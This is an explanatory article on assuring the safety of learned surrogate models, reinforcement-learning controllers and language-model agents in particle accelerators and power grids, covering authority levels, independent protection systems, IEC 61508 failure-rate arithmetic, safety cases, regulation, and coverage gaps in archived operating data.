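# Safety assurance of learned surrogate models and controllers in particle accelerators and other critical infrastructure

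## How learned models are used to run accelerators and power grids

A surrogate model is a fast learned model that stands in for a slow simulation or a physical plant. A learned controller is a model, trained from data or in simulation, that chooses control settings. Operators of particle accelerators and electricity grids use both to forecast plant behavior, find better settings and, in some control rooms, apply those settings without a person approving each one. Assuring the safety of such a model means showing, before and throughout its use, that its errors will not harm the plant. This is difficult largely because engineers often train these models on an archive of the plant's past settings and sensor readings, which covers only the conditions in which the plant has run. Under other conditions, the model still produces an output, but it may be badly wrong and look no different from an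 accurate one.

### Steering a beam

An accelerator brings charged particles such as protons or electrons to high energy and delivers them to a target, a detector or another accelerator. The particles travel through an evacuated pipe as a beam, usually in short bunches. Dipole magnets bend the beam, quadrupole magnets focus it, and small corrector magnets steer it back toward the middle of the pipe. Radio-frequency (RF) cavities, which are metal chambers that hold an oscillating electric field, add energy and keep the bunches together. The control system gives every device a setpoint, which is the value it should hold, such as a current for a magnet's power supply or a voltage and a phase (the timing of the oscillation) for a cavity. Itow, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Future of Artificial Intelligence for Science in Japan 2024 Community Report* that the largest machines have thousands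 of subsystems and millions of monitored variables.

Operators look for setpoints that give the beam they want with little beam loss, which occurs when particles leave the intended path and strike the machine. These particles heat the parts they hit, make them radioactive and can damage them. They can also make a superconducting magnet quench, or abruptly lose its superconductivity (Anzalone, *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, 2026). Tuning is slow because a change to one magnet alters the beam that every later magnet receives. The machine also drifts, so the same settings give a different beam as parts age or the surroundings warm up. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (Rajput, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes operators tuning for hours, especially at the start of a run after a long shutdown.

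### Dispatching a grid

Generation and consumption on a power grid have to match at every moment. When they do not, the frequency moves away from its nominal value, 50 hertz in Europe, and the operator has to call on reserve power, as Steiner explains in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, an account from the Swiss grid operator Swissgrid. Dispatch, the decision about how much each generator produces, has to meet demand without loading any line so heavily that it overheats, and it has to keep the voltage at each point within a set range.

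An optimal power flow calculation finds the cheapest generator settings that meet demand within those physical limits. Suppose a town needs 100 megawatts (MW). Generator A, some distance away, produces at €20 per megawatt-hour, and generator B, in the town, at €50. Supplying everything from A would cost €2,000 an hour, but the line from A can carry only 70 MW. The cheapest feasible option is therefore 70 MW from A and 30 MW from B, which costs 70 × 20 + 30 × 50 = €2,900 an hour. Real grids can have thousands of connection points. Their alternating-current equations are nonlinear, and a change at one generator shifts flows and voltages in many places at once.

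### Feedback controllers and what a surrogate adds

The conventional way to hold a setpoint is feedback. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller measures the error e, the gap between the desired and the measured value, and applies the correction

u = K₁·e + K₂·(the sum of e over time) + K₃·(the rate of change of e).

If a magnet supply should deliver 100 amperes and delivers 99, a PID controller's proportional term raises the current at once. The integral term grows as long as a small error persists, and the derivative term damps the overshoot. Engineers choose a constant for each term. Anzalone calls such controllers reliable and well understood, but they need new constants for each machine configuration and work poorly when devices affect one another. It matters for safety that they respond to an error a sensor has already measured, because a poor correction then shows up in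 the next reading.

A surrogate predicts what a setting would do before anyone tries it. Physics simulations can do the same, but they are often too slow. In *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams*, Wulff and Lasheen (2026) needed three to four minutes to simulate a single beam manipulation at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. Itow and colleagues mention design simulations that take thousands of compute-hours. Grid operators have the same problem because they must check so many cases. According to Brookhaven Lab's *From Vision to Reality*, the operator MISO, which covers 15 US states and Manitoba, checks about 10,000 contingencies (what-if cases such as the loss of a line) every few minutes. Full alternating-current models are too slow for this, and the usual approximation omits voltages. GENCO, a neural network from IBM Research and its partners, finds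 least-cost generator settings up to 85 times faster than a conventional solver, at a cost within 0.3% of the optimum.

A solution can cost close to the optimum and still break a limit. In the town example, sending 70.2 MW down the 70 MW line overloads it, though the cost is within 0.3% of the optimum. GENCO has corrective layers that push its answers toward physical consistency, and its developers recommend passing suspect cases to a classical solver. They do not present it as a replacement for real-time tools.

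Sometimes no adequate physics model exists. Rajput and colleagues give the example of the beam halo, the thin cloud of scattered particles around the main beam, whose losses operators reduce by trial and error. At Fermilab, St. John and colleagues found it hard to build an accurate simulator of the Booster accelerator's magnet power supplies, so they trained a neural network on operating data to imitate the supplies' response. Engineers also assemble such models into a running copy of a whole machine and keep updating it from sensors. They call this copy a digital twin or, in *Twinac* (Miceli, Pathak and Sauers, 2025), a virtual accelerator.

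### Four uses

What separates the uses of learned models, for safety purposes, is how much stands between the model's output and the plant.

Some learned models give forecasts to human operators, who decide how to act on them. Britain's system operator, NESO, uses a learned solar forecasting tool called Quartz Solar in its control room. It combines satellite images with weather data and updates its forecast minute by minute, while conventional weather predictions arrive only every few hours and miss fast-moving cloud. Its developer, Open Climate Fix, reports in *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025) that it is 2.8 times more accurate than the tools NESO used before. A bad forecast leads NESO to buy the wrong amount of reserve power unless an operator catches the error.

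Learned models are also used to warn of faults. Rajput and colleagues describe work at the Spallation Neutron Source in Tennessee to predict errant beam, meaning beam about to stray from its path. Faults are rare, so an ordinary classifier has few examples to learn from. The researchers instead used a network that judges how alike two recordings are, which let them pair each faulty recording with many normal ones. A version that also takes the beam settings as an input did better across different settings, but the study found that the model would need continual updating as the machine drifted. Most such work has used curated data or short live trials.

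Models can also help in the search for better settings. In Bayesian optimisation, a common method at accelerators, the computer tries a setting, measures the result, fits a small surrogate to all the results so far and uses the surrogate's prediction and uncertainty to pick the next trial. Chubu Electric in Japan does the search in advance. It calculated the best voltage-control settings for a year of historical grid conditions and trained models to reproduce them (Fukuzawa, Asami and Osaki, 2026, *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence for Voltage and Reactive Power Control*). Since May 2023, the models have used live data to give operators settings for generator voltages, transformers and compensation equipment. The older method used voltage setpoints calculated for the most severe conditions, which was cautious but meant that the generators contributed little to voltage adjustment.

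In closed-loop control, the output goes directly to the plant. Between January and May 2025, Swissgrid turned a decision-support tool into an automatic one, the Optimizer Autopilot. A learned model forecasts the imbalance between supply and demand, and an optimiser then buys the cheapest mix of reserve energy to cover it. Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025) reports that the Autopilot makes 96% of activations, that the average forecast error has fallen from 81 to 51 MW, and that projected annual costs are down 23%. The savings bring somewhat more risk, because better forecasts let the Autopilot commit to cheaper reserves early, and it has to reverse some of those purchases when a forecast is wrong. These counter-activations rose by about a tenth. Operators oversee the system and check results regularly.

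### Reinforcement learning

Whereas the Autopilot learns a forecast and uses a conventional optimiser to choose actions, reinforcement learning trains a controller to choose them. At each step the controller receives a state (a description of the plant), takes an action (a change of settings) and gets a reward (a number that scores the result). The rule it uses to choose an action from the state is called the policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the r's are successive rewards and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. For a grid, *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration for Real-Time Optimal Power Flow* (2026) uses the current demands and previous generator outputs as the state, and new generator power and voltage setpoints as the action. The designer has to weigh generation cost against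 overloaded lines and out-of-range voltages.

Training a controller by trial and error takes many attempts, most of them poor early on, so engineers usually do it on a surrogate. Wulff and Lasheen did this for CERN's Proton Synchrotron, which splits each incoming bunch into three as one step in preparing beam for the Large Hadron Collider. Their controller adjusts two RF phases and one voltage to make the three bunches even. Training took tens of thousands of steps, and at one beam cycle every 30 to 60 seconds, the phase part alone would have taken three to six weeks on the real machine. They instead simulated about 60,000 combinations of settings in advance and interpolated between them. They gave the controller a large reward for reaching the target, a small penalty for every step short of it and a bigger penalty for leaving the simulated range.

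The system transferred imperfectly from simulation to the real machine. A separate network that estimates phase errors from the beam's shape was accurate to within a tenth of a degree in simulation, but only to within a few degrees on measured beam. The trained policies worked only when they started near good settings. The two succeeded when used in sequence, with the network making a coarse correction and the policies refining it. The system has been available as a fully autonomous controller since March 2025. In a stress test with deliberate disturbances, it restored beam quality within a few steps each time, and in three months of normal operation it needed fewer than ten steps.

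The Fermilab work stopped at an earlier stage. Its policy did about twice as well as the existing PID controller on a surrogate model of the Booster, and the team tested the hardware on a bench. The comparison with the PID controller is evidence about the real Booster only to the extent that the surrogate resembles it.

### Unfamiliar inputs and two kinds of uncertainty

How closely a surrogate matches the plant depends on the operating conditions. For example, suppose a model predicts the temperature of the cooling water leaving a magnet from the magnet's current and the temperature of the water going in. Its training data runs from October to April. A reading from an ordinary March day is in-distribution, meaning that it resembles the training data. If the thermometer's readings scatter by half a degree, predictions will miss by about that much no matter how many more winters of data the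 engineers collect. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data.

If a model is trained on winter data and the incoming water in July is ten degrees warmer than any in the archive, the July input is out-of-distribution. Whether the model's error there is small or enormous cannot be determined from the winter data. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of training data or an ill-fitting model, and one summer of readings would reduce it. An input can also be out-of-distribution because it combines familiar values in a new way. For example, high current and warm water may each appear in the archive but never on the same day.

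Swissgrid's forecast model needs two years of historical data. New price rules for January 2026 would encourage market participants to run deliberate imbalances that help the grid as a whole, but the historical data contained no such reactions. Swissgrid warned that the Autopilot might buy energy to cover a shortfall that participants were already correcting, and so overshoot. A model trained only on recent data would handle these reactions better but, Swissgrid expected, do worse the rest of the time.

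### From a model error to harm

A wrong prediction can cause harm only if a controller or a trusting operator changes a setpoint because of it and the change takes the plant out of its safe range. The protection system then acts, either in time or too late. Anzalone treats the step from prediction to action as an open problem for accelerators, because an action that the surrogate predicts to be safe may still exceed the real machine's limits.

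Optimisation makes a controller more likely to choose a bad setting than the surrogate's average error would suggest. The optimiser searches for the settings with the best predicted results, and these include settings where the surrogate's predictions are too favourable. A surrogate that is accurate for 99 settings in 100 can therefore still lead the controller to choose the one it gets wrong. At CERN, for example, the voltage policy sometimes settled on a poor setting, though only beam quality was at stake. Wulff and Lasheen suspected that measured bunch lengths did not match the simulated ones at certain beam intensities, so they retrained the policy without bunch lengths as an input.

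With a more powerful beam or a smaller safety margin, the same kind of error could send particles into the equipment. Normally the machine protection system, an independent network of sensors and automatic stops, shuts off the beam, and the facility loses operating time. If the system acts too late, the beam can damage equipment, and repairs take far longer than the stop would have. People are mostly out of the beam's reach because they stay outside the shielded tunnel while it runs, except at medical accelerators, which aim a beam at a patient.

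A grid can cause all three kinds of harm. Suppose that a learned model puts the limit of the line in the town example at 80 MW on a hot, still afternoon when the wire can safely carry only 70. The optimiser raises A to 80 and lowers B to 20. The line overheats, protection disconnects it, and the town loses four-fifths of its supply. In a grid with many routes, the power shifts to other lines and may overload those too. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) gives such cascades as a reason for checking a learned controller's actions before they take effect. A blackout endangers people who depend on hospital equipment, heating or traffic signals. In this example, the harm occurs even though protection works correctly. An accelerator can nearly always be made safe by switching off the beam, but a grid operator who switches off the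 supply causes a blackout.

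## Deciding what a learned component may control and what must be shown first

How much evidence a learned component needs depends on what it is allowed to do to the plant and how bad a mistake could be. Engineers can give it authority at four levels: offline study, advice to an operator, setpoints within limits, and direct feedback. Consequences also vary within a level, so a controller that focuses a microscope at an experimental station can operate under fewer restrictions than one that steers a high-power beam. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026), a planning method for organisations considering AI, bases the rigor of the safeguards on the consequences of the particular use.

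### Four levels of authority

In offline study, nothing the model produces goes to the plant. *Brilliance* (2026) describes a system of this kind, in which a language model writes and runs programs for a beam simulator to design new synchrotron light sources (electron rings that produce X-rays) and to calibrate the model of an existing one. Users of such a system need to know that its answers agree with a trusted simulation and with measurements not used in the fitting. However, a system can move beyond offline study without any change to its software. If physicists use the calibrated model to compute magnet corrections and load them into the real ring, the system is influencing a beam, and the evidence for offline use is no longer enough.

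When a model advises an operator, its errors affect the plant through what the operator does. Its developers therefore have to show that operators can tell bad advice from good in the time they have. False alarms make this hard. If one beam pulse in 10,000 is errant, a predictor that catches 95% of errant pulses and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones will catch 95 of the 100 errant pulses in a million and raise 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real, and operators would soon ignore them.

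In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies advise plant owners to compare false positives with the base rate of real events. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies also warn that staff may come to rely on a tool, lose the skill to run the plant by hand and miss what the tool misses.

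At the third level, the component writes setpoints itself, within limits that conventional software enforces, and ordinary feedback controllers hold the devices to those setpoints. CERN's bunch-splitting controller and Swissgrid's Autopilot are roughly at this level. Since nobody checks each action, engineers have to show that every combination of settings inside the limits is safe, or that a safety filter will stop the unsafe ones. Limiting each device separately does not guarantee that the combinations are safe. Two corrector magnets that can each move the beam by 2 mm can together move it by 4 mm, which is too far if the pipe leaves only 3 mm of room. The engineers also need to test the component on the real plant in each operating regime where it will run, and to have a fallback that they have tested.

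In direct feedback, the component drives the hardware at the speed of the process. Fermilab's Booster cycles 15 times a second, so a controller that corrects its magnets on every cycle has 67 milliseconds per correction, too little time for an operator to review each one. The evidence has to show that the controller always responds in time, that the loop stays stable and that a failed sensor does not cause a violent response. Good average accuracy is weak evidence for any of these. CISA and its partners advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. At this level, a person can approve the controller, its limits and the periods when it runs, but not its individual actions.

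### Language-model agents and human approval

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model plans a task and calls software tools to carry it out. Such an agent can span several levels, because it may search an archive, propose a procedure and run it within one conversation.

The best-documented case in accelerator operations is the Accelerator Assistant at the Advanced Light Source (ALS), a synchrotron in Berkeley, California. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on the ring's insertion devices, magnet arrays with an adjustable gap that make the beam radiate. A user asked the assistant to find the range of gaps each device had used in the previous three days, then sweep the device across that range and back while measuring the beam's height.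 The aim was to see whether the beam size depended on the direction of the sweep.

The agent wrote a complete plan before it called any tool. It found the control-system names of the devices in a database of about 10,000 important channels, retrieved their history and generated a measurement script. The script visited 30 gap settings, waited five seconds at each and took five readings. The sweep took about an hour and showed no significant dependence on direction. Preparation took the agent a few minutes and would have taken an expert several hours.

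The ALS requires an operator to approve anything the agent writes to the control system. Analysis runs in a read-only mode by default, and generated code passes an automatic check and runs in an isolated container. The request also limited the scan to a range taken from recent archive values, so the agent moved each device only through gaps at which the ring had recently operated, although not necessarily in the same combinations.

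Approval protects the machine only if the operator can spot an error in the plan. A script that addresses the wrong device, or waits too briefly between steps, may look reasonable. Hellert and colleagues present one representative experiment and do not report how many plans were faulty or how many errors reviewers caught, so the quality of the review is unknown. The agent runs on a software framework that Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc designed for several kinds of plant (*Osprey*, 2025). Its users can change the approval settings during a session by typing a command that turns on plan review or restricts approval to selected operations. An assessor would want to know who may change these settings and which limits apply regardless of them.

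The Advanced Photon Source (APS), a larger synchrotron near Chicago, also uses Osprey but gives it narrower authority. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that most of its uses there are read-only. In one, the agent searched two years of archives to count how often each beam position monitor had dropped out, and identified the worst ones for repair. Where the agent may write, software checks each command against a list of permitted channels and a limit for each channel.

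The APS restricts these writes to well-defined measurements. For example, the agent can measure the beam's emittance (roughly, how much the beam spreads) in the injector by choosing and running an existing scan routine. A reviewer has to check the choice of routine and its parameters, which is easier than checking a new program. The platform cannot yet arbitrate between two agents that try to use the same part of the machine, and this has not been a problem only because writes are so tightly limited.

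Du and colleagues recommend that each approval name the device and the proposed change, that software check the approval again just before execution, and that no agent treat a remembered approval as permission for a later action. They also recommend enforcing physical limits in the firmware, the control library or the tool that the agent calls, rather than relying on the agent to enforce them. From a security perspective, CISA and its partners similarly consider that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in industrial plants. An agent can still run a procedure under these rules, as long as something else determines whether the procedure is safe.

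### Protection that works without the model

The last safeguard is the plant's protection system, which in an accelerator measures beam loss directly. The Large Hadron Collider has about 4,000 loss monitors around its ring, most of them gas-filled chambers. When particles stray into the beam pipe or a magnet, they create a shower of secondary particles that ionises the gas in nearby chambers and produces a current. Electronics add up this current over several periods and compare each total with a threshold. The periods range from 40 microseconds, for catching sudden losses, to more than a minute, for catching slow heating.

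If a total is too high, the electronics withdraw a signal called the beam permit. Fast magnets then deflect the whole beam into a graphite block within about three turns of the ring, or 0.3 milliseconds. The beam may circulate only while the permit is present, so a cut cable or a failed power supply also stops the beam. In a linear accelerator, the system can stop the beam at its source.

On a grid, protective relays measure current and voltage and open a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a fault. A distance relay divides voltage by current to get the impedance, which is proportional to the distance to a short circuit. For a line with an impedance of 10 ohms, engineers might set the relay to trip without delay when the reading is below 8 ohms, so that it reacts to faults in the nearest 80% of the line. A short circuit halfway along the line gives a reading of 5 ohms, and the relay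 and breaker typically clear it in about a tenth of a second.

Heavy load combined with low voltage also reduces this ratio. During the August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, some long-reaching relays treated overloads as distant faults and disconnected lines that had no short circuit. A learned dispatch tool that loads lines heavily could trigger such relays even with no fault on the grid.

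Protection should share as little as possible with the learned component. If a beam position monitor drifts and both the controller and the interlock rely on it, the controller steers the beam toward the wall to correct a false reading while the interlock registers a centred beam. Separate sensors and processors avoid this, and the learned component should be unable to change the protection thresholds. The same separation helps against attackers. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) reports that researchers in Saman Zonouz's laboratory have shown that false data can mislead AI systems, and that Zonouz aims for a grid that keeps operating safely even when an AI system has failed or an attacker controls it.

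A controller needs to perform well even behind good protection, because trips take away running time. At the ALS, any beam interruption stops dozens of experiments for at least 30 minutes, and sometimes for several hours. One unnecessary trip a day would therefore take up at least 2% of the running time, or about 100 hours in a 5,000-hour year. Frequent trips also weaken the safety argument, because the protection could fail on each one.

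### Safety integrity levels and failure-free hours

Engineers quantify this with IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems. Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on such systems working correctly. The standard has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a protective function needed no more than once a year, the level depends on the probability that the function fails when called on. That probability must be between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 for SIL 1, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for SIL 2, and ten times lower again for each further level.

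Suppose that a certain accident is tolerable once in 5,000 years, and that the plant gets into the dangerous condition once in ten years. The protection may then fail at most

10 / 5,000 = 0.002

of the time, which falls in the SIL 2 band. Now a learned controller takes over and drives the plant into that condition once a year. The tolerable probability drops to 1 / 5,000 = 0.0002, which is SIL 3. The controller has made the existing protection inadequate without touching it.

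A component that acts continuously has no separate demands to count, so the standard uses dangerous failures per hour. How much testing would it take to show that a learned controller meets such a target? Suppose that it passes n independent trials without a failure. If its true probability of failure per trial is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

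(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

The same holds for operating hours. With a constant failure rate λ, the chance of no failure in t hours is e^(−λt), and setting this to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3 / t. To show a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, the controller must run for 3 / 10⁻⁵ = 300,000 hours without failure, which is 34 years of continuous operation.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free running needed to show the rate is below the top of the band |
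|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

A single dangerous failure during the test raises the required test time from 34 years to 54. CERN's bunch-splitting controller had a three-month record in normal operation. Even if it ran continuously without failing, that record would rule out only failure rates above about one a month. For the single ALS experiment, n is 1, and the exact formula allows a failure probability of up to 95%.

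Thirty-four identical plants could collect the required hours in a year, but most large accelerators are one of a kind. A simulator can run thousands of hours overnight, but the results apply to the real machine only where the simulator is accurate. The calculation assumes that test conditions resemble those in service and that the component stays the same. Strictly speaking, if engineers retrain the model because the plant has drifted, the count of hours starts again.

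The same arithmetic applies to conventional software, whose faults are systematic, meaning that the same input produces the same wrong result every time. IEC 61508 therefore has developers follow strict methods of specification, design, review and testing, with more demanding methods at higher safety integrity levels, rather than relying on operating hours. Many of these methods depend on a person being able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it. In a neural network, thousands or millions of fitted numbers determine the behavior, and nobody can identify which ones implement a given requirement.

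Under IEC 61508, 10⁻⁵ is also the lowest dangerous failure rate that engineers may claim for an ordinary control system, one they have not built to the standard's safety requirements. This suggests that a learned component can go in the ordinary control layer, with a modest claim for its reliability, while conventional protection carries the safety function and has enough integrity to cover the controller's mistakes.

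A learned component can still help with protection if it can trigger a shutdown but never block one. An errant-beam predictor that shuts off an accelerator early leaves the conventional interlocks as effective as before, and its false alarms only waste beam time. Engineers should not claim that it reduces risk until they can demonstrate it. This approach works less well on a power grid, where an unnecessary disconnection can do harm.

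### Making the argument in a safety case

Because direct statistical proof is out of reach, developers have to combine several weaker kinds of evidence in a safety case. A safety case consists of a claim about the system, evidence such as test records and analyses, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. For a learned controller of steering magnets, the top claim might be that the controller will not cause damage by beam loss at a stated beam current. One branch of the argument is that all permitted settings keep the beam inside the pipe, with simulations and beam measurements as evidence. A second branch is that the protection system would stop the beam before damage if the first branch were wrong, with measured response times as evidence. A reviewer can then challenge particular steps, for example by asking whether anyone made the beam measurements at the stated current.

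AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. It has six stages:

1. Scoping fixes what the component does, where it will operate and which of the plant's safety requirements fall to it.
2. Developers translate those requirements into ones that they can test on a model, such as a maximum error in predicted beam position.
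3. They show that the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced with respect to those requirements.
4. They justify the choice of model and the way they trained it.
5. They verify the model on data that the training team did not use.
6. They show that it still meets the requirements after integration into the real system, with real sensors and real delays.

The winter-trained cooling-water model described earlier would fail at the third stage if its scope included July. Its developers could collect summer data, or narrow the scope to the months their data covers and arrange a fallback for the rest of the year. AMLAS does not set a pass mark for any stage, so the developers have to justify their own. The plant's engineers still need a safety case for the surrounding system.

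The people who write a safety case usually want the system to go into service, and they may collect support for a conclusion they already hold. The official inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft and its 14 crew in 2006 found this fault in the aircraft's safety case, whose writers had assumed that the aircraft type was safe because it had a long service record. People may make the same assumption about a learned controller that has worked well for several months. The safety case should therefore record the tests that could have shown its claim to be false, and someone who did not build the system should review it.

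### What binds and what advises

Most documents specifically about AI in industrial control are advisory. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report by the two main international standards bodies, is the closest companion to IEC 61508. It classifies uses of AI by their relation to the safety function, from AI that makes decisions inside that function to AI that is separated from it well enough to have no effect on it. It also classifies AI technologies by whether existing safety standards can handle them fully, only with additional methods, or not at all. As a technical report, it contains no requirements. The follow-up project, TS 22440, is meant to supply them, with guidance and worked examples in separate parts, but a technical specification binds a plant only if a contract or a regulator calls for it.

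The guidance from CISA and its partners is also voluntary. The agencies recommend that owners test a system first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic non-production systems with hardware in the loop, and only then in production. They also recommend that owners set thresholds at which the plant reverts to non-AI control. They concede that current international AI standards mostly address ordinary information technology, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required for critical infrastructure.

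The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, classes AI safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, water or heating as high-risk. Their providers must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and robustness. These rules were due to apply from August 2026. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an amendment has moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU law regulates, partly because the supporting technical standards were late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Companies that follow such a standard can presume that they comply with the corresponding part of the Act.

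It is unclear which grid tools the category covers. The Act's 2024 text defines safety components to include those whose failure endangers people or property, which could cover a dispatch controller. But the accompanying explanation describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure and are not needed for it to function. A learned overload alarm fits that description better than a learned dispatch controller, although the controller could do more damage. Research accelerators are not on the list, and the Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research.

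NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of North America's bulk power grid, sets standards that are mandatory in the United States and much of Canada. These standards can constrain AI without mentioning it, because they require certified operators to staff the real-time control positions at reliability coordinators and transmission operators, and they require the grid to stay within its operating limits whatever tool recommended the settings. NERC's white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations is advisory and treats these tools mainly as support for operators.

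The nuclear regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada published joint principles for AI in September 2024. They recommend matching the scrutiny of a system to its autonomy and the consequences of its failure, and designing the plant to tolerate that failure. The paper creates no new obligations, but changes that affect safety must still comply with the nuclear operator's licence. Similarly, a US Department of Energy order requires a written safety assessment and operating bounds for each accelerator at the department's laboratories, and a learned controller must stay within those bounds like any other equipment. The order mainly protects people and the environment, so laboratories largely use their own judgement about risk to the machine itself.

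### Whether adoption is outrunning safeguards

In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and then struggled to cope with cyber threats, and they cite large cloud outages as a risk they had foreseen. These precedents make the claim plausible, but they do not measure how much control authority learned components have today or what protection backs them up.

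Other evidence supports the first half of the claim. Based on a survey of staff at utilities and oil and gas companies, S&P Global (2026) described AI adoption in the energy industry as aggressive and not always well managed. However, the survey covered AI across the business, and a tool that drafts maintenance reports poses a different risk from one that sets generator output. Lee (2026) argues that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than security monitoring, but Lee heads Dragos, which sells such monitoring.

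The evidence is more mixed for control authority. Power Magazine reports that utilities are writing policies for AI and in many cases keep systems tied to critical infrastructure isolated. The ALS and the APS both withheld broad write access from their agents, though facilities that publish their safeguards may well be more careful than average. The claim looks strongest for standards, since EU legislators postponed their own rules partly because the standards were not ready.

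*New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) describes a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. If the others switched off a malfunctioning controller, running the plant by hand would be only a temporary or partial remedy, so they would need a conventional automatic controller ready to take over.

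## Finding the operating conditions missing from archived data

A safety case for a learned component has to show that the training data covers the conditions in which the component will run. Archived data seldom covers them, because staff recorded it while trying to run the plant well, which means avoiding most of the conditions the plant can reach. The cause of a gap largely determines whether waiting for more data will fill it.

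### Gaps that good operation creates

Operators keep a good setting once they find it, so an archive can hold many records from a narrow range of conditions. Suppose a corrector magnet can take any current from −10 to +10 amperes, and operators hold it between 2.9 and 3.1 for a year. At five readings a second, the archive gains 158 million records, all from 1% of the magnet's range. Even within that 1%, the data may show little about how the magnet affects the beam. If 1 ampere moves the beam by 0.5 mm, the whole recorded range moves it by 0.1 mm, which a position monitor with 0.1 mm of scatter can barely detect.

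Feedback control further narrows the range of conditions in archived data. *Uncertainty Aware ML-based surrogate models for particle accelerators* (Schram, Rajput and colleagues, 2022) describes the archive used for learned models of Fermilab's Booster. On every cycle, a PID regulator adjusts the current in the Booster's bending magnets to cancel disturbances from nearby accelerators, temperature changes and the mains frequency. To collect a lot of data with little disruption to the machine, the team took nearly all of it with the regulator on and only a small amount with it off or with different constants. The error is typically about 0.1% of the current at injection with the regulator on, but can reach a few percent with it off.

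The archive has few examples of large regulation errors, which a new controller will produce if it regulates badly. Early in its training on the surrogate, a reinforcement-learning controller spends much of its time in conditions where the surrogate has the least data. The archive also has no data from late summer or autumn, since it covers only June to mid-July 2019 and December 2019 to April 2020.

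Feedback can even reverse the apparent effect of a setting. Let d be a disturbance in the magnet current, in amperes, and u the regulator's correction, so that the remaining error is

e = d + u.

Raising the correction u by 1 ampere raises the error e by 1 ampere. Suppose the regulator cancels nine-tenths of every disturbance d, so that u = −0.9d and e = 0.1d = −u/9. A model trained to predict e from u alone will then predict that raising u by 1 ampere lowers e by 0.11 ampere. The model predicts e very accurately while the old regulator is running, but its predicted effect of u has the wrong sign for any controller that replaces it.

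Recording the disturbances only partly helps. The Booster data includes the mains frequency and the magnet current of the neighbouring Main Injector, but not temperature. Even if an archive contained d, u would always equal −0.9d, so a model could divide the effect between the two in countless ways and fit the data equally well.

The same ambiguity arises whenever operators change settings together. Suppose they always increase the current in two quadrupole magnets by the same amount, and the beam grows by 4 micrometres for each ampere added to both. The first magnet may contribute all 4 micrometres, or 2, or none. Models based on each of these possibilities fit the archive perfectly, but they predict different beam sizes when a controller changes the current in only one magnet. More years of data from the same operation would not help identify the correct model.

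### Rare events, discarded records and new conditions

Grid operators nearly always avoid insecure states, in which a limit is already broken or the loss of a line or generator would make the grid unstable. As a result, historical data often lacks both insecure states and the boundary between them and secure states, according to *Efficient Database Generation for Data-driven Security Assessment of Power Systems* (2018). *Semi-Supervised Multi-Task Learning Based Framework for Power System Security Assessment* (2024) likewise describes such data as having too few insecure points to train an accurate model.

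A rare event can also consist of common events in an unusual sequence. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. Automatic switches reconnected the line several times in case the fault had cleared, and the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. NERC's *Incident Review* found that the protection system cleared each fault correctly, within 66 milliseconds. But many data centres in the area had controls that counted voltage dips and switched the site to backup power after three within a minute. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at once.

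In all, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of data-centre load. Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz, against a nominal 60. Voltage rose to 7% above nominal, so operators disconnected equipment that supports it. The grid was not harmed, but its operators had not anticipated the event, and planners had historically prepared for the sudden loss of large generators rather than large loads. A model trained on isolated dips could not have learned the counting rule, which has no effect until the third dip.

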